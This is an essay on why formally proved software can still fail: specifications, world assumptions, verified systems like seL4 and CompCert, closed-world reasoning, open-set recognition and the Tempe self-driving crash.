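A description of the world can leave things out and still be true, but the designers cannot prove much from it until they add that nothing they left out makes a difference. A requirement about the outside world very often needs such a statement, because a guarantee that something will never happen, or will happen only in certain circumstances, has to exclude every other cause.

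### Judging a model against the world

Ladkin's most philosophical objection to Smith adapts an eighteenth-century argument against John Locke. On a common reading, Locke held that people perceive only ideas of objects and not the objects themselves. Bishop Berkeley replied that people could then never tell whether an idea resembled its object, since they would have nothing to compare it with. Ladkin argued that, similarly, if designers could reach the world only through a model, they couldn't tell whether it was a model of an aeroplane or of a turnip. They evidently can tell, so they have some access to the world that doesn't go through the model, and in at least some cases they could use that access to describe the world directly in the specification.

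This would be a serious problem if Smith had held that people have access to the world only through a model, but he wrote that they often discover how good their model is by acting on it. An industrial robot that has calculated the position of a wheel can use cameras or force sensors to check whether the wheel is there. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, recalls watching a robot that evidently made no such check. It picked up a toy block and dropped it because the block was slightly out of place, while the program kept running "perfectly".

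Ladkin's objection does succeed against Smith's claim that there is no theory of how models relate to the world, if this means that there is no good way to judge a model. Scientists and engineers constantly judge models by using them to make predictions. Barwise added that for some models people have more than a record of success. For example, they may understand why a description fits a computer that they built themselves. Smith's claim still holds in a weaker form, which is that people have to look at the world to find out whether W is true, however much they work on the proof.

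Being able to look is not enough, either. Engineers had known about lunar echoes for years before the Thule alarm.

### What the verifiers had promised

Another possible answer to Smith is that advocates of proving programs correct already accepted his point. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist and perhaps the best-known of these advocates, agreed that a proof does not establish that a program will be useful. In *A position paper on Software Reliability* he described the specification as a contract between a program's writers and its users. Later he distinguished the "correctness problem", how to build something that meets the specification, from the "pleasantness problem", whether anyone would want such a thing. He intended the specification to be a firewall between the two. Programmers would solve the first by manipulating symbols, and the second would be left to psychology and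 experiment.

Dijkstra (1988) took the separation very far in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, proposing an introductory programming course in which students would prove all their programs correct and never run one. To remove the temptation, the university would make sure that none of its computers could run the language.

His distinction answers Smith's complaint about the word "correctness", since people who define their terms openly have not misled anyone. But "pleasantness" is an odd name for what went wrong at Thule, because it covers both of Smith's gaps and makes a false statement about radar echoes sound like a matter of taste. Ladkin similarly combined the two gaps when he divided a system into requirements, hardware and everything in between, which put wrong wishes and wrong assumptions under "requirements".

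About twenty years after Dijkstra's remark, Jackson argued in *Engineering and Software Engineering* that the firewall is impossible to build for systems that act in the world. He compared them to a pendulum clock, which works only in certain surroundings. It needs gravity of about the right strength, and it fails on a ship at sea or under water. Early pendulum clocks also ran faster in winter and slower in summer. Their makers designed a pendulum that compensated for temperature, rather than declaring the clock correct for one season of the year. In Jackson's view, the people responsible for a system are also responsible for what it does in its surroundings, so a radiotherapy system has to be judged by the doses that patients receive and not by its software.

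Jackson later said that no intelligible specification can cleanly separate the software from its surroundings. This is hard to reconcile with his 1997 account, in which a specification tells programmers all they need to know about the environment. The earlier view seems better for a simple interface, and the later one for a system whose software and surroundings constantly affect each other. In both cases, someone on the project has to be responsible for W.

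Ladkin partly avoided this problem by making the promises conditional. If a program provably achieves P on working hardware, its makers can promise "P, or the hardware is faulty", and no hardware failure can break that promise. They can also promise that the system will behave properly if its operators follow their instructions. Such promises help show whether to call an engineer or a programmer when something goes wrong. The makers of the Thule system could likewise have promised accurate warnings "unless something other than a missile returns strong echoes". They would have kept that promise on 5 October 1960, but the officers at NORAD would have been no better able to tell whether missiles were on their way. As Ladkin said of human operators, whether the condition holds is not a question of logical rigour.

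### Fetzer's attack and Barwise's answer

The dispute over verification intensified in 1988, when the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, that the whole idea rested on a confusion. He held that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but can learn what a running program will do only from experience, because it is a physical cause of physical events. He concluded that no method could guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability, even in theory.

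This resembles Smith's argument, but Fetzer doubted C, the description of the computer, while Smith doubted W, which failed at Thule.

*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), a letter from ten computer scientists, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the editors for printing it. The ten said Fetzer had attacked a position nobody held, because no one in the field had claimed to provide absolute guarantees about programs on real hardware. Fetzer, who called them "The Gang of Ten", answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had claimed just that. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from relative verification, which applies to machines but is never conclusive. The magazine's editor, Peter Denning, defended the decision to publish and noted that the article had gone through four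 rounds of revision.

The best evidence of what the verifiers had promised is a sentence Hoare wrote in 1969. As Fetzer quoted it, and Barwise copied it from him, Hoare claimed that people can work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by pure deduction. But Richard Dudley, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out in a letter to Barwise's column that Hoare had written of executing the program "in any given environment", and that both men had left out those four words. Dudley took them to refer to the hardware and other software that a program needs. He also noted that in 1986 Hoare declared that computers are mathematical machines and programs are mathematical expressions, but then added that all the actual evidence was against these principles.

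Barwise admitted the misquotation but thought the missing words were ambiguous. If the "environment" is the physical setting, Hoare's claim is false for the reasons Fetzer gave. If it is a mathematical description of that setting, the claim is true, but its usefulness depends on how accurate the description is. The verifiers had made some sweeping statements, and so had promised more than their defenders admitted, but less than Fetzer claimed, because they had usually attached a qualification that was easy to overlook.

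Barwise thought that people on both sides kept confusing a mathematical model with the thing it modeled, a mistake he named the Fallacy of Identification. He argued that program correctness depends on a description of the computer, and that descriptions of computers are unusually good. Citing Smith, he added that computer *system* correctness, which is whether the machine carries out its task in the real world, also depends on a description of its surroundings and its users. He called describing the solar system "a piece of cake" compared with describing a user, since a good description of her might have to include what she believes about the program, what she wants and how well she can handle a mouse.

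If Smith was right, Fetzer attacked verification at its strongest point, because engineers know far more about their chips than about everything a radar might detect.

By the end of the dispute, the parties disagreed less than their tone suggested. Barwise and McCarthy both classed program verification as applied mathematics, and Fetzer insisted in a message to an online discussion group that he had consistently accepted that it could exist in that form. The argument has not entirely ended, however. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) takes only a few lines to refute the claim that verification is impossible. If a specification is true whatever happens, every program provably meets it, including programs on real machines. Such a specification would be useless for a warning system, though, because it requires nothing of the program.

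### How much follows

After these objections, Smith's argument applies only to programs whose requirements concern the world outside the computer. Proving that such a program meets its requirements takes assumptions about that world, usually including that nothing else makes a difference. The proof doesn't support those assumptions, so people have to check them by observation, and they can check only what they think of or happen to come across.

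Some of Smith's allies went much further than he did. The closing remark of Smith's paper is also the title of an essay by Henry Thompson and a British group, Computing and Social Responsibility, *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*. Thompson argued that even correct software on reliable hardware would not make an adequate launch-on-warning system, because nobody can list in advance all the situations the system might meet. He gave the example of a billing program that subtracts the units a customer has paid for from the units used and sends a bill for the difference. When the difference is zero, it sends a bill for £0.00. He concluded that reliable automatic systems for launching missiles or keeping nuclear reactors safe would never be possible.

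An incomplete list does not by itself justify this. It means that no system is infallible, but a fallible system can still be reliable enough to use. Bridges also depend on assumptions that nobody can prove, and people trust them because engineers have seen many bridges stand and have learned from the ones that fell. Thompson's case depends on a further condition, which he stated. The company that sends out a bill for £0.00 can apologise and correct the program, but after a mistaken launch there might be nobody left to correct anything. The argument is therefore much stronger for launch-on-warning than for billing, even though both programs have incomplete specifications.

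Smith's argument applies to people as well as computers. He thought that a person with only a few seconds to decide whether to destroy Europe should make people just as uneasy as a machine with the same job, since the person would also have to rely on a partial description. He suggested to the physicians in Budapest that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

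## Where formally proved systems have failed

If Smith was right, a program with a sound proof can still fail, but the fault should lie in what the proof takes as given: the description of the computer, the assumptions about its surroundings, or the requirement itself. In 1985 this was hard to test because the proved programs Parnas had seen were short. Programmers have since proved the correctness of a compiler, an operating-system kernel and several network services, some with tens of thousands of lines of code and proof, and other people have spent years trying to break them.

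### Three network services

Online services often keep copies of their data on several machines, so that losing one machine does no harm. The machines exchange messages to agree on the order of requests, and the rules for these exchanges, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which had a proof that a computer had checked step by step.

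The search took more than eight months. The researchers read the code and the specifications, guessed which assumptions might be false, and tested their guesses. One of their tools simulated faults that occur in real networks and disks, such as duplicate messages or disk writes that stop halfway. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs that people had reported in unproved systems.

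"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs across three systems. Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the tools that run the proof checker, and two were in specifications. The study found none in the proved protocols.

Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by UDP, which can lose messages or deliver them twice. When an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. When a Verdi server restarted, it treated any failure to open its saved file as meaning the file did not exist. Even if the real cause was that the operating system had too many files open, the server then answered as though it had never received the earlier requests. Both are gaps between the model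 and the world, and as with the moon, the missing knowledge was available, since network programmers know that UDP loses messages.

A Verdi server crashed when another machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function from the proved code ran out of memory while listing the missing requests. The proof covered the list the function would produce but not the memory it would need, so it relied on the false assumption that the computer would have enough.

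The specification bugs caused no wrong answers, but they made the proofs guarantee less than users might think. IronFleet ignored duplicate requests, as most applications need, but its specification did not require this. The researchers changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed the proof checker. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. In Smith's terms, this is a gap between what people want and what they write down, although here the researchers and developers also disagreed about what they wanted.

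One bug was in the tool that ran IronFleet's proof checker. The tool read only the first line of the checker's report, so it missed a later line recording that the prover had crashed. Whenever that happened, it passed every program, including ones whose proofs were plainly false. The researchers noticed the bug because incompatible libraries made the prover in IronFleet's own download crash.

The absence of protocol bugs in the proved systems is good evidence for proving programs. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unproved systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems are much larger, have far more users and were searched for bugs in a different way. But they had looked specifically for protocol bugs in the proved systems. They suggest that they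 found none because a mistake in proved code survives only if a matching mistake in the specification or the checker hides it, whereas a mistake in the shim layer can survive without one. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code of the three, had no shim-layer bugs.

### A proved compiler

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it along with ten others. They used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault.

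"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The tests found six mistranslation bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a formally proved core, all in the unproved part that first reads the program. In one case, CompCert evaluated −1 ≤ 1 as false because it treated −1 as an unsigned integer, which turned it into a very large positive number.

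Two further bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of numbers in some instructions. Those instructions have only 16 bits for a number, so the lowest they can hold is −32,768. CompCert produced one containing −44,432, and the proof did not rule this out. The next program in the chain caught the error, as the developers had assumed it would.

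CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the code that reads programs, partly in response to these reports. Csmith ran on the new version for about six years of processor time without finding a mistranslation. CompCert was also the only compiler tested in which the researchers found no bugs in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster.

This is probably the best evidence that proofs work, but Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so the six years are no evidence about those. Regehr, one of the researchers, later wrote that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its developers described C and the processor correctly. But a compiler is an easy case for proof, because its requirement relates one written language to another and both have published definitions. Ladkin's point about programs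 that need no doubtful model applies to most of what CompCert does.

### The seL4 kernel and the speed of memory

seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that its C code meets its specification, and for some processors they extended the proof to the machine instructions. They also proved that the kernel keeps one program's private data from leaking to another.

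*What the Proofs Assume* lists what seL4's developers took for granted in their proofs about the kernel. They assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up are correct, that the hardware behaves as their formal description predicts, and that no other device, such as a network card, writes over the kernel's memory. In the part of the argument about how the kernel reaches its own memory, the proof checker does not force them to consider every necessary condition, so they ask readers to trust that they did. The proof about secrets also assumes that the description of the hardware includes every channel through which information can pass, which the developers say they know is false.

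Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that became public in January 2018, leak data through a channel of this kind. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the instructions may already have copied data into the cache, a small memory that is faster to read than main memory. A hostile program can therefore make the processor run instructions that depend on a secret, then time its own reads and work out the secret from which of them were fast.

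According to Healthcare Innovation's *Meltdown-Spectre amplifies call for new hardware-software contract*, Intel's statement described the affected devices as "operating as designed". That was accurate in the sense that the processors were following their instruction set, a published description of what each instruction does. Programmers rely on this description, but Heiser, who leads the research group behind seL4, pointed out in *For Safety's Sake* (2018) that it leaves out how long anything takes. Heiser argued that programmers can use such a description to prove that a program gives the right answers, but not that it keeps secrets. A journal had accepted the paper two months before the news.

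As in Ladkin's red jacket example, the instruction set specification omitted timing but contained nothing false. The omission did little harm to ordinary programs for forty years. It mattered once programs were required to leak no information, because that requirement covers every channel, including those the specification leaves out.

The flaws did not refute any of seL4's proofs. The kernel still met its specification, and the proof about secrets still held for the channels in its hardware description, but users no longer had a reason to apply that proof's conclusion to real processors. To defend against both flaws on Intel-type processors, the developers had to add code that the proofs did not cover. They released it in April 2018, in seL4 (2018) version 9.0.0, and their seL4 release tables list both defences as "not verified".

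Heiser's slides for the talk *We Need a New Hardware-Software Contract* (2019) appear to distinguish timing channels, a recognised problem for decades, from speculative execution, which few people had thought of as a threat. Gerwin Klein, one of the seL4 kernel's verifiers, told the seL4 mailing list in June 2021 that research like that behind Spectre amounts to testing the hardware model and finding where it fails. His team had once found that its own model left out a whole register. Such omissions are easy to fix once somebody finds them, but manufacturers leave some of a chip's internal state undocumented. Klein noted that people can search for this state systematically but can never know that they have found it all.

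The group now asks for a better description of the hardware. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports on work to prove that the kernel prevents leaks through timing. These proofs "rely entirely on a new hardware–software contract". If manufacturers keep to such a contract, the proofs will cover a whole class of attacks without anyone having to list them, but somebody still has to check whether a given chip keeps to it.

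seL4's record otherwise resembles CompCert's. The security fixes in seL4 (2024) version 13.0.0 affected only areas that nobody had proved. The same is true of a crash that the developers fixed in seL4 (2025) version 14.0.0, which had been in the kernel since version 4.0.0. Unproved versions may also get less testing, so the proofs may not deserve all the credit. And users can easily end up with one of those versions. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that somebody who has downloaded seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel, let alone a verified system.

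### What a proof about a neural network covers

The apple classifier had no specification to be proved against, because nobody could define a bruise. But people can sometimes state one thing that a learned system must never do. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for 45 small neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the two speeds. It gives a score to each of five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The advice with the lowest score wins. One of the properties is that if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not win. The researchers defined this situation as a box of inputs:

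- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, and the other's at least 960

The box contains far too many inputs to try one by one, so the proof uses the network's structure. Each of its 300 internal units adds up weighted numbers and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which units pass on zero, the network is a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve, but there are 2^300 such combinations. Reluplex first drops the rule about zeros and looks for an input that breaks the property, then repairs the units that violate the rule. It splits a unit into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing. If no case yields a counterexample, the property holds throughout the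 box. This property held for all 42 networks on which it was tested.

No number of test flights could provide that guarantee, but it is narrow. The box covers about one part in 40 million of the full input range, and the proof does not cover an aircraft at 1,900 feet. Even inside the box, the proof rules out one bad piece of advice without showing that the turn the network chooses is the right one. The five numbers also come from sensors. If the other aircraft is at 1,600 feet but the sensors report 16,000, the network receives an input from outside the box, and the proof does not apply.

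Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. By 2025 the best could handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, though the largest networks have many billions. A typical proof shows that no small change to the brightness of the pixels in one particular photograph will change the classifier's answer. The packing shed could in principle have such a proof for each of its October pictures. Those proofs would not cover pictures taken under new lamps, which would change every pixel by more than the proofs allow, or pictures of new apples.

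### Guarantees for powerful AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of much more capable AI systems on proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the Zave–Jackson formula, the world model is W and the safety specification is R.

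The proposal takes Smith's point into account by defining its guarantee as relative to the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argued that the proposal fails because of this dependence on the model. A proof is about symbols, and a strong guarantee about, say, the effects of a new drug on people would require a far more detailed model of the human body than biology can supply, along with precise measurements of the body's starting state. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann (2025), who co-wrote the proposal, agreed that no proof gives certainty about the physical world, but thought this approach could still give much better assurance than testing alone.

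Supporters can also answer that a model doesn't have to be detailed if it is cautious. A model of a warehouse could let people walk anywhere at up to some maximum speed, and a robot could be proved never to hit anyone under that assumption without a theory of why people walk where they do. This works well when the danger is simple and the space is small. In general, though, a weaker W is more likely to be true, but less can be proved from it. Giving probabilities to several rival models helps when one of them is roughly right, but a cause that appears in none of them still gets no probability.

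Engineers design every part of a processor, yet the processor model used in seL4's proofs omitted the channel that Spectre exploited. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to model a human body or an economy. However, seL4's developers had published their assumptions, so users could tell which guarantees Spectre affected.

### When AI writes the proofs

The time required used to be a good practical objection to formal proof, because experts needed years to prove even a small kernel correct. That is changing quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Some included proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of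 his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted that he had failed to imagine it would also find the proofs.

Programmers use the same kind of language to prove programs, so it should become much easier to prove both that W and S imply R and that a program meets S. Of the 16 bugs in the three network services, easier proofs could have prevented many of those in the shim layer, if somebody had first described the network and the disk correctly. They would not have revealed that IronFleet's specification lacked a requirement. An AI system that writes both the program and the proof might make such omissions more dangerous, since a program without the missing feature passes the proof check just as easily and may be simpler to write.

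Someone has to read the formal statement even in pure mathematics. After OpenAI announced one of its results, Szeider (2026) checked in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* whether the Lean statement expressed what mathematicians meant by it. It did, although with a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper.

That result also shows what happens to proofs when their premise turns out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention three of the statements. The task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the whole list. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), introduced by Impagliazzo and Paturi in 1999, was the conjecture that every method needs exponentially many steps, about 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an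 AI-written proof that ETH is false, and Anthropic soon released its own. A month later, Cook (2026) described a simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Researchers had used the hypothesis to prove many other results. For example, if ETH is true, then finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among n people also takes exponential time. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the failure of ETH does not make such conclusions false. The implication still holds, and finding the group may still take exponential time, but the proof no longer gives a reason to think so. Similarly, an alarm at Thule at moonrise was no longer evidence of missiles, though there could still have been some.

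Before October, the evidence for ETH was also rather like the evidence for an assumption about the world. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes an old draft in which Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch gave one reason for believing such hypotheses, which was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. He now suggests replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis, which, like a cautious W, would be safer but would support weaker conclusions.

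The two cases differ in how people could discover the error. ETH is about abstract objects, so a proof could settle it before any computer failed, whereas the designers of the Thule radar could have learned that their assumption about echoes was false only from knowledge of the sky. No computer will ever fail because of ETH. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 statements and conditions, which is far more than any machine could store.

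## Closed-world assumptions and unknown unknowns

To prove that a radar raises an alarm only for missiles, its designers must assume that they have listed everything else that returns a strong echo. Programs that answer questions from a database constantly rely on this kind of assumption, usually with good reason. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named it the closed-world assumption, and his *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) works out its logic, using an airline as one example.

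### No listed flight, no flight

Suppose a small airline's database holds this table:

| Flight | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Vancouver | Toronto |
| 102 | Toronto | Paris |
| 103 | Montreal | Paris |

Suppose a traveller asks whether there is a flight from Vancouver to Paris. The table of flights doesn't list one, but it doesn't rule one out either. Ordinary logic therefore leaves the question open, which Reiter called the open-world assumption. A booking clerk would answer no, treating a flight missing from the table as one that doesn't exist.

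To get that answer from a program, Reiter added a second set of statements to the database. If DB is everything in the database, the extra set is

EDB = { not P : P is a simple positive statement that does not follow from DB }

and the program may use anything that follows from DB and EDB together. "Flight 101 goes from Vancouver to Paris" does not follow from the table, so its denial belongs to EDB. The same is true for flights 102 and 103, and the answer is no.

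The closed-world assumption saves a lot of typing because false statements don't have to be written down. With three flights and four cities, there are 36 possible statements of the form "flight F goes from A to B", of which 3 are true and 33 are false. With 1,000 flights and 200 cities, there are nearly 40 million, and all but 1,000 are false.

Reiter made clear that the closed-world assumption requires the database's owners to know everything relevant about the subject. An airline's own timetable comes close to meeting this condition, because the airline decides which flights exist. But a clerk may not yet have entered a new charter flight, or a traveller may mistake one airline's timetable for a list of every airline's flights. In either case, the program answers no when asked about a missing flight, just as it would if the flight did not exist.

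One kind of gap does show up as a contradiction. Suppose the clerk knows that a new flight, 104, goes to Paris from either Toronto or Montreal, and enters exactly that. Neither city follows from the entry, so EDB includes the negation of each, and adding these negations makes the database inconsistent. Reiter proved that a consistent database stays consistent when such negations are added if each entry is a plain fact or a rule with at most one positive conclusion. This result covers many practical databases, but it only rules out contradictions, and a timetable without the charter flight is still consistent.

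The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains that, in a database with rules, the assumption means the rules for a conclusion cover every case in which that conclusion is true. This turns "if" into "only if", so "missiles return strong echoes" becomes "only missiles return strong echoes".

In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981), Reiter separated out a related assumption, domain closure, under which the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. Without it, a program can't answer yes when asked whether every flight to Paris starts in Toronto or Montreal, because an unlisted flight could start anywhere. At Thule, the moon was an unlisted individual of this kind.

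### Conditions that nobody can list

Some programming languages, including Prolog, apply a version of Reiter's rule whenever a programmer writes "not". A post office might use this line to screen parcels:

```
accept(X) :- parcel(X), not prohibited(X).
```

Suppose a post office's program searches for a proof that a parcel's contents are prohibited, and accepts the parcel if the search ends without one. Logicians call this negation as failure. If the post office has listed only fireworks, petrol and knives as prohibited, the program will accept a box of damaged lithium batteries. The designers could instead make it accept only items listed as permitted, which would reject the batteries but also every harmless item they forgot to list. They can't make either list complete, but they can choose whether the program wrongly accepts dangerous items they missed or wrongly rejects harmless ones.

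The problem is harder for actions. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) gives the example of starting a car. The engine needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but there must also be no potato in the tail pipe, and nobody could list every condition of that sort. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. An action's consequences are just as hard to list, which researchers call the ramification problem.

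McCarthy proposed a method called circumscription to deal with the missing conditions. The designer writes that a car with fuel and a charged battery starts unless it is abnormal, and the program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the stated facts allow. If A(P) stands for everything stated about a property P, circumscribing P means asserting

A(P), and there is no smaller p for which A(p) also holds

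where a smaller p applies to some of the things that P applies to and to nothing else. No stated fact makes the car abnormal, so it should start. If somebody adds that there is a potato in the tail pipe and that a blocked pipe makes a car abnormal, the conclusion no longer follows. Ordinary deduction never works like this, because in it a new premise can't remove an old conclusion. Circumscription also copes with flight 104. The smallest sets of flights that fit the clerk's entry have it leaving from just one of the two cities, so there is no contradiction.

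But if nobody tells the program about the potato, it still predicts that the car will start. The word "abnormal" leaves room for conditions that the designer hasn't thought of, but it doesn't help the program detect when one of them applies.

### One hundred percent of a short list

Most image classifiers have a closed list built into their arithmetic. Suppose the packing shed starts to handle pears and plums as well as apples and buys a classifier that gives each fruit a score. A formula called softmax turns the K scores, z₁ to z_K, into shares that add up to 100%:

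share of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

A classifier whose only classes are apple, pear and plum gives a tennis ball on the conveyor belt scores of 4 for apple, 1 for pear and 0 for plum. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives 93.6% apple, 4.7% pear and 1.7% plum.

Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same percentages, since the formula depends only on the differences between scores. Low scores for all three fruits might have indicated that the object was something else, but softmax discards that information. At best, the 93.6% is the probability of an apple given that the object is an apple, a pear or a plum. If u is the chance that it is none of these, the probability of an apple is only (1 − u) × 93.6%, and the classifier in effect sets u to zero.

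Dietterich's group at Oregon State University trained a vision system to sort insects from freshwater streams into 54 groups, and it did well on a separate test set. But real samples from a net also contain leaves, twigs and other creatures, and the system would have had to assign each of these to one of the 54 groups. The researchers tried making it decline to answer when its confidence was low. At the confidence threshold where the two error rates were equal, it rejected more than 20% of the insects it should have recognised and accepted more than 20% of the things it should have rejected.

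The obvious alternative is to add a class for "everything else". But the model has to learn that class from examples, and training on leaves and twigs teaches it little about bottle caps. Boult and colleagues argue in *Learning and the Unknown* that neither a background class nor a confidence threshold is enough, because "uncertain is not unknown". An unfamiliar object can fall well inside the region that the model assigns to a familiar class.

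Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), gave the task a formal definition. In open-set recognition, some classes appear in testing that were absent from training, and the system has to either name a known class or reject the input. They illustrated the difficulty with a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds by a flat boundary. Everything on one side of the boundary counts as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data, and that includes a raccoon. They measured this danger as

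open space risk = (space labelled "dog" that is far from known examples) / (all space labelled "dog")

and proposed minimising a sum of this risk and the errors on the training data. Their own method puts a second boundary on the far side of the dogs, so that the label covers a slab instead of half of all possible inputs. The slab still stretches away without limit in other directions, and a raccoon that resembles a dog closely enough will fall inside it.

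They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes) )

The target classes are those that the system has to identify. For the insect classifier, with 54 training and 54 target classes, openness is zero if the test contains only the same 54, about 16% if it also contains 46 other kinds, and about 68% if it also contains 946 others. Researchers can calculate openness in an experiment because they know which classes they held back, but they can't calculate it for a stream, where the number of other kinds is unknown.

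### Two meanings of "unknown unknown"

Dietterich distinguished known unknowns, the uncertain aspects of the world that a system can reason about, from unknown unknowns, which its model of the world leaves out. A program that gives a patient a 30% chance of pneumonia is dealing with a known unknown. If the patient's disease is not among the program's possible diagnoses, it is an unknown unknown. Dietterich thought no amount of effort would eliminate unknown unknowns. A complete description of the world would also be undesirable for a learned system, because the error rate tends to rise with the complexity of what the system has to learn and to fall only with more training data.

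Other researchers use the term for any mistake that a classifier makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats. It may learn to go by colour alone and then confidently call a white dog a cat, even though "dog" is one of its classes. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) treats Dietterich's unmodelled aspects of the world as one of several causes of confident mistakes, which seems a sensible way to relate the two meanings. In the hardest cases, which fit both meanings, the designers did not list the kind of thing and the system does not flag it as unfamiliar.

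Reiter noticed the connection with databases early. *On Reasoning by Default*, his survey of rules such as the closed-world assumption, opens with the lines "If I don't know I don't know / I think I know".

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving the car, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the software's behavior almost second by second.

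The system sorted the objects around it into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its category. For example, the usual goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as standing still. It gave pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a marked crossing, and there was none where the woman crossed.

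The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
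| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them apparently stationary. It never labelled her a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it might have predicted from her movement that she would cross, even without assigning her a goal.

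The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so they had made it delay braking for one second in such cases while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

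A rough calculation suggests that the discarded positions mattered. When the system first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 50 metres away and travelling at nearly 45 mph. Within its own braking limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction at that point would have left just enough room. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 metres away.

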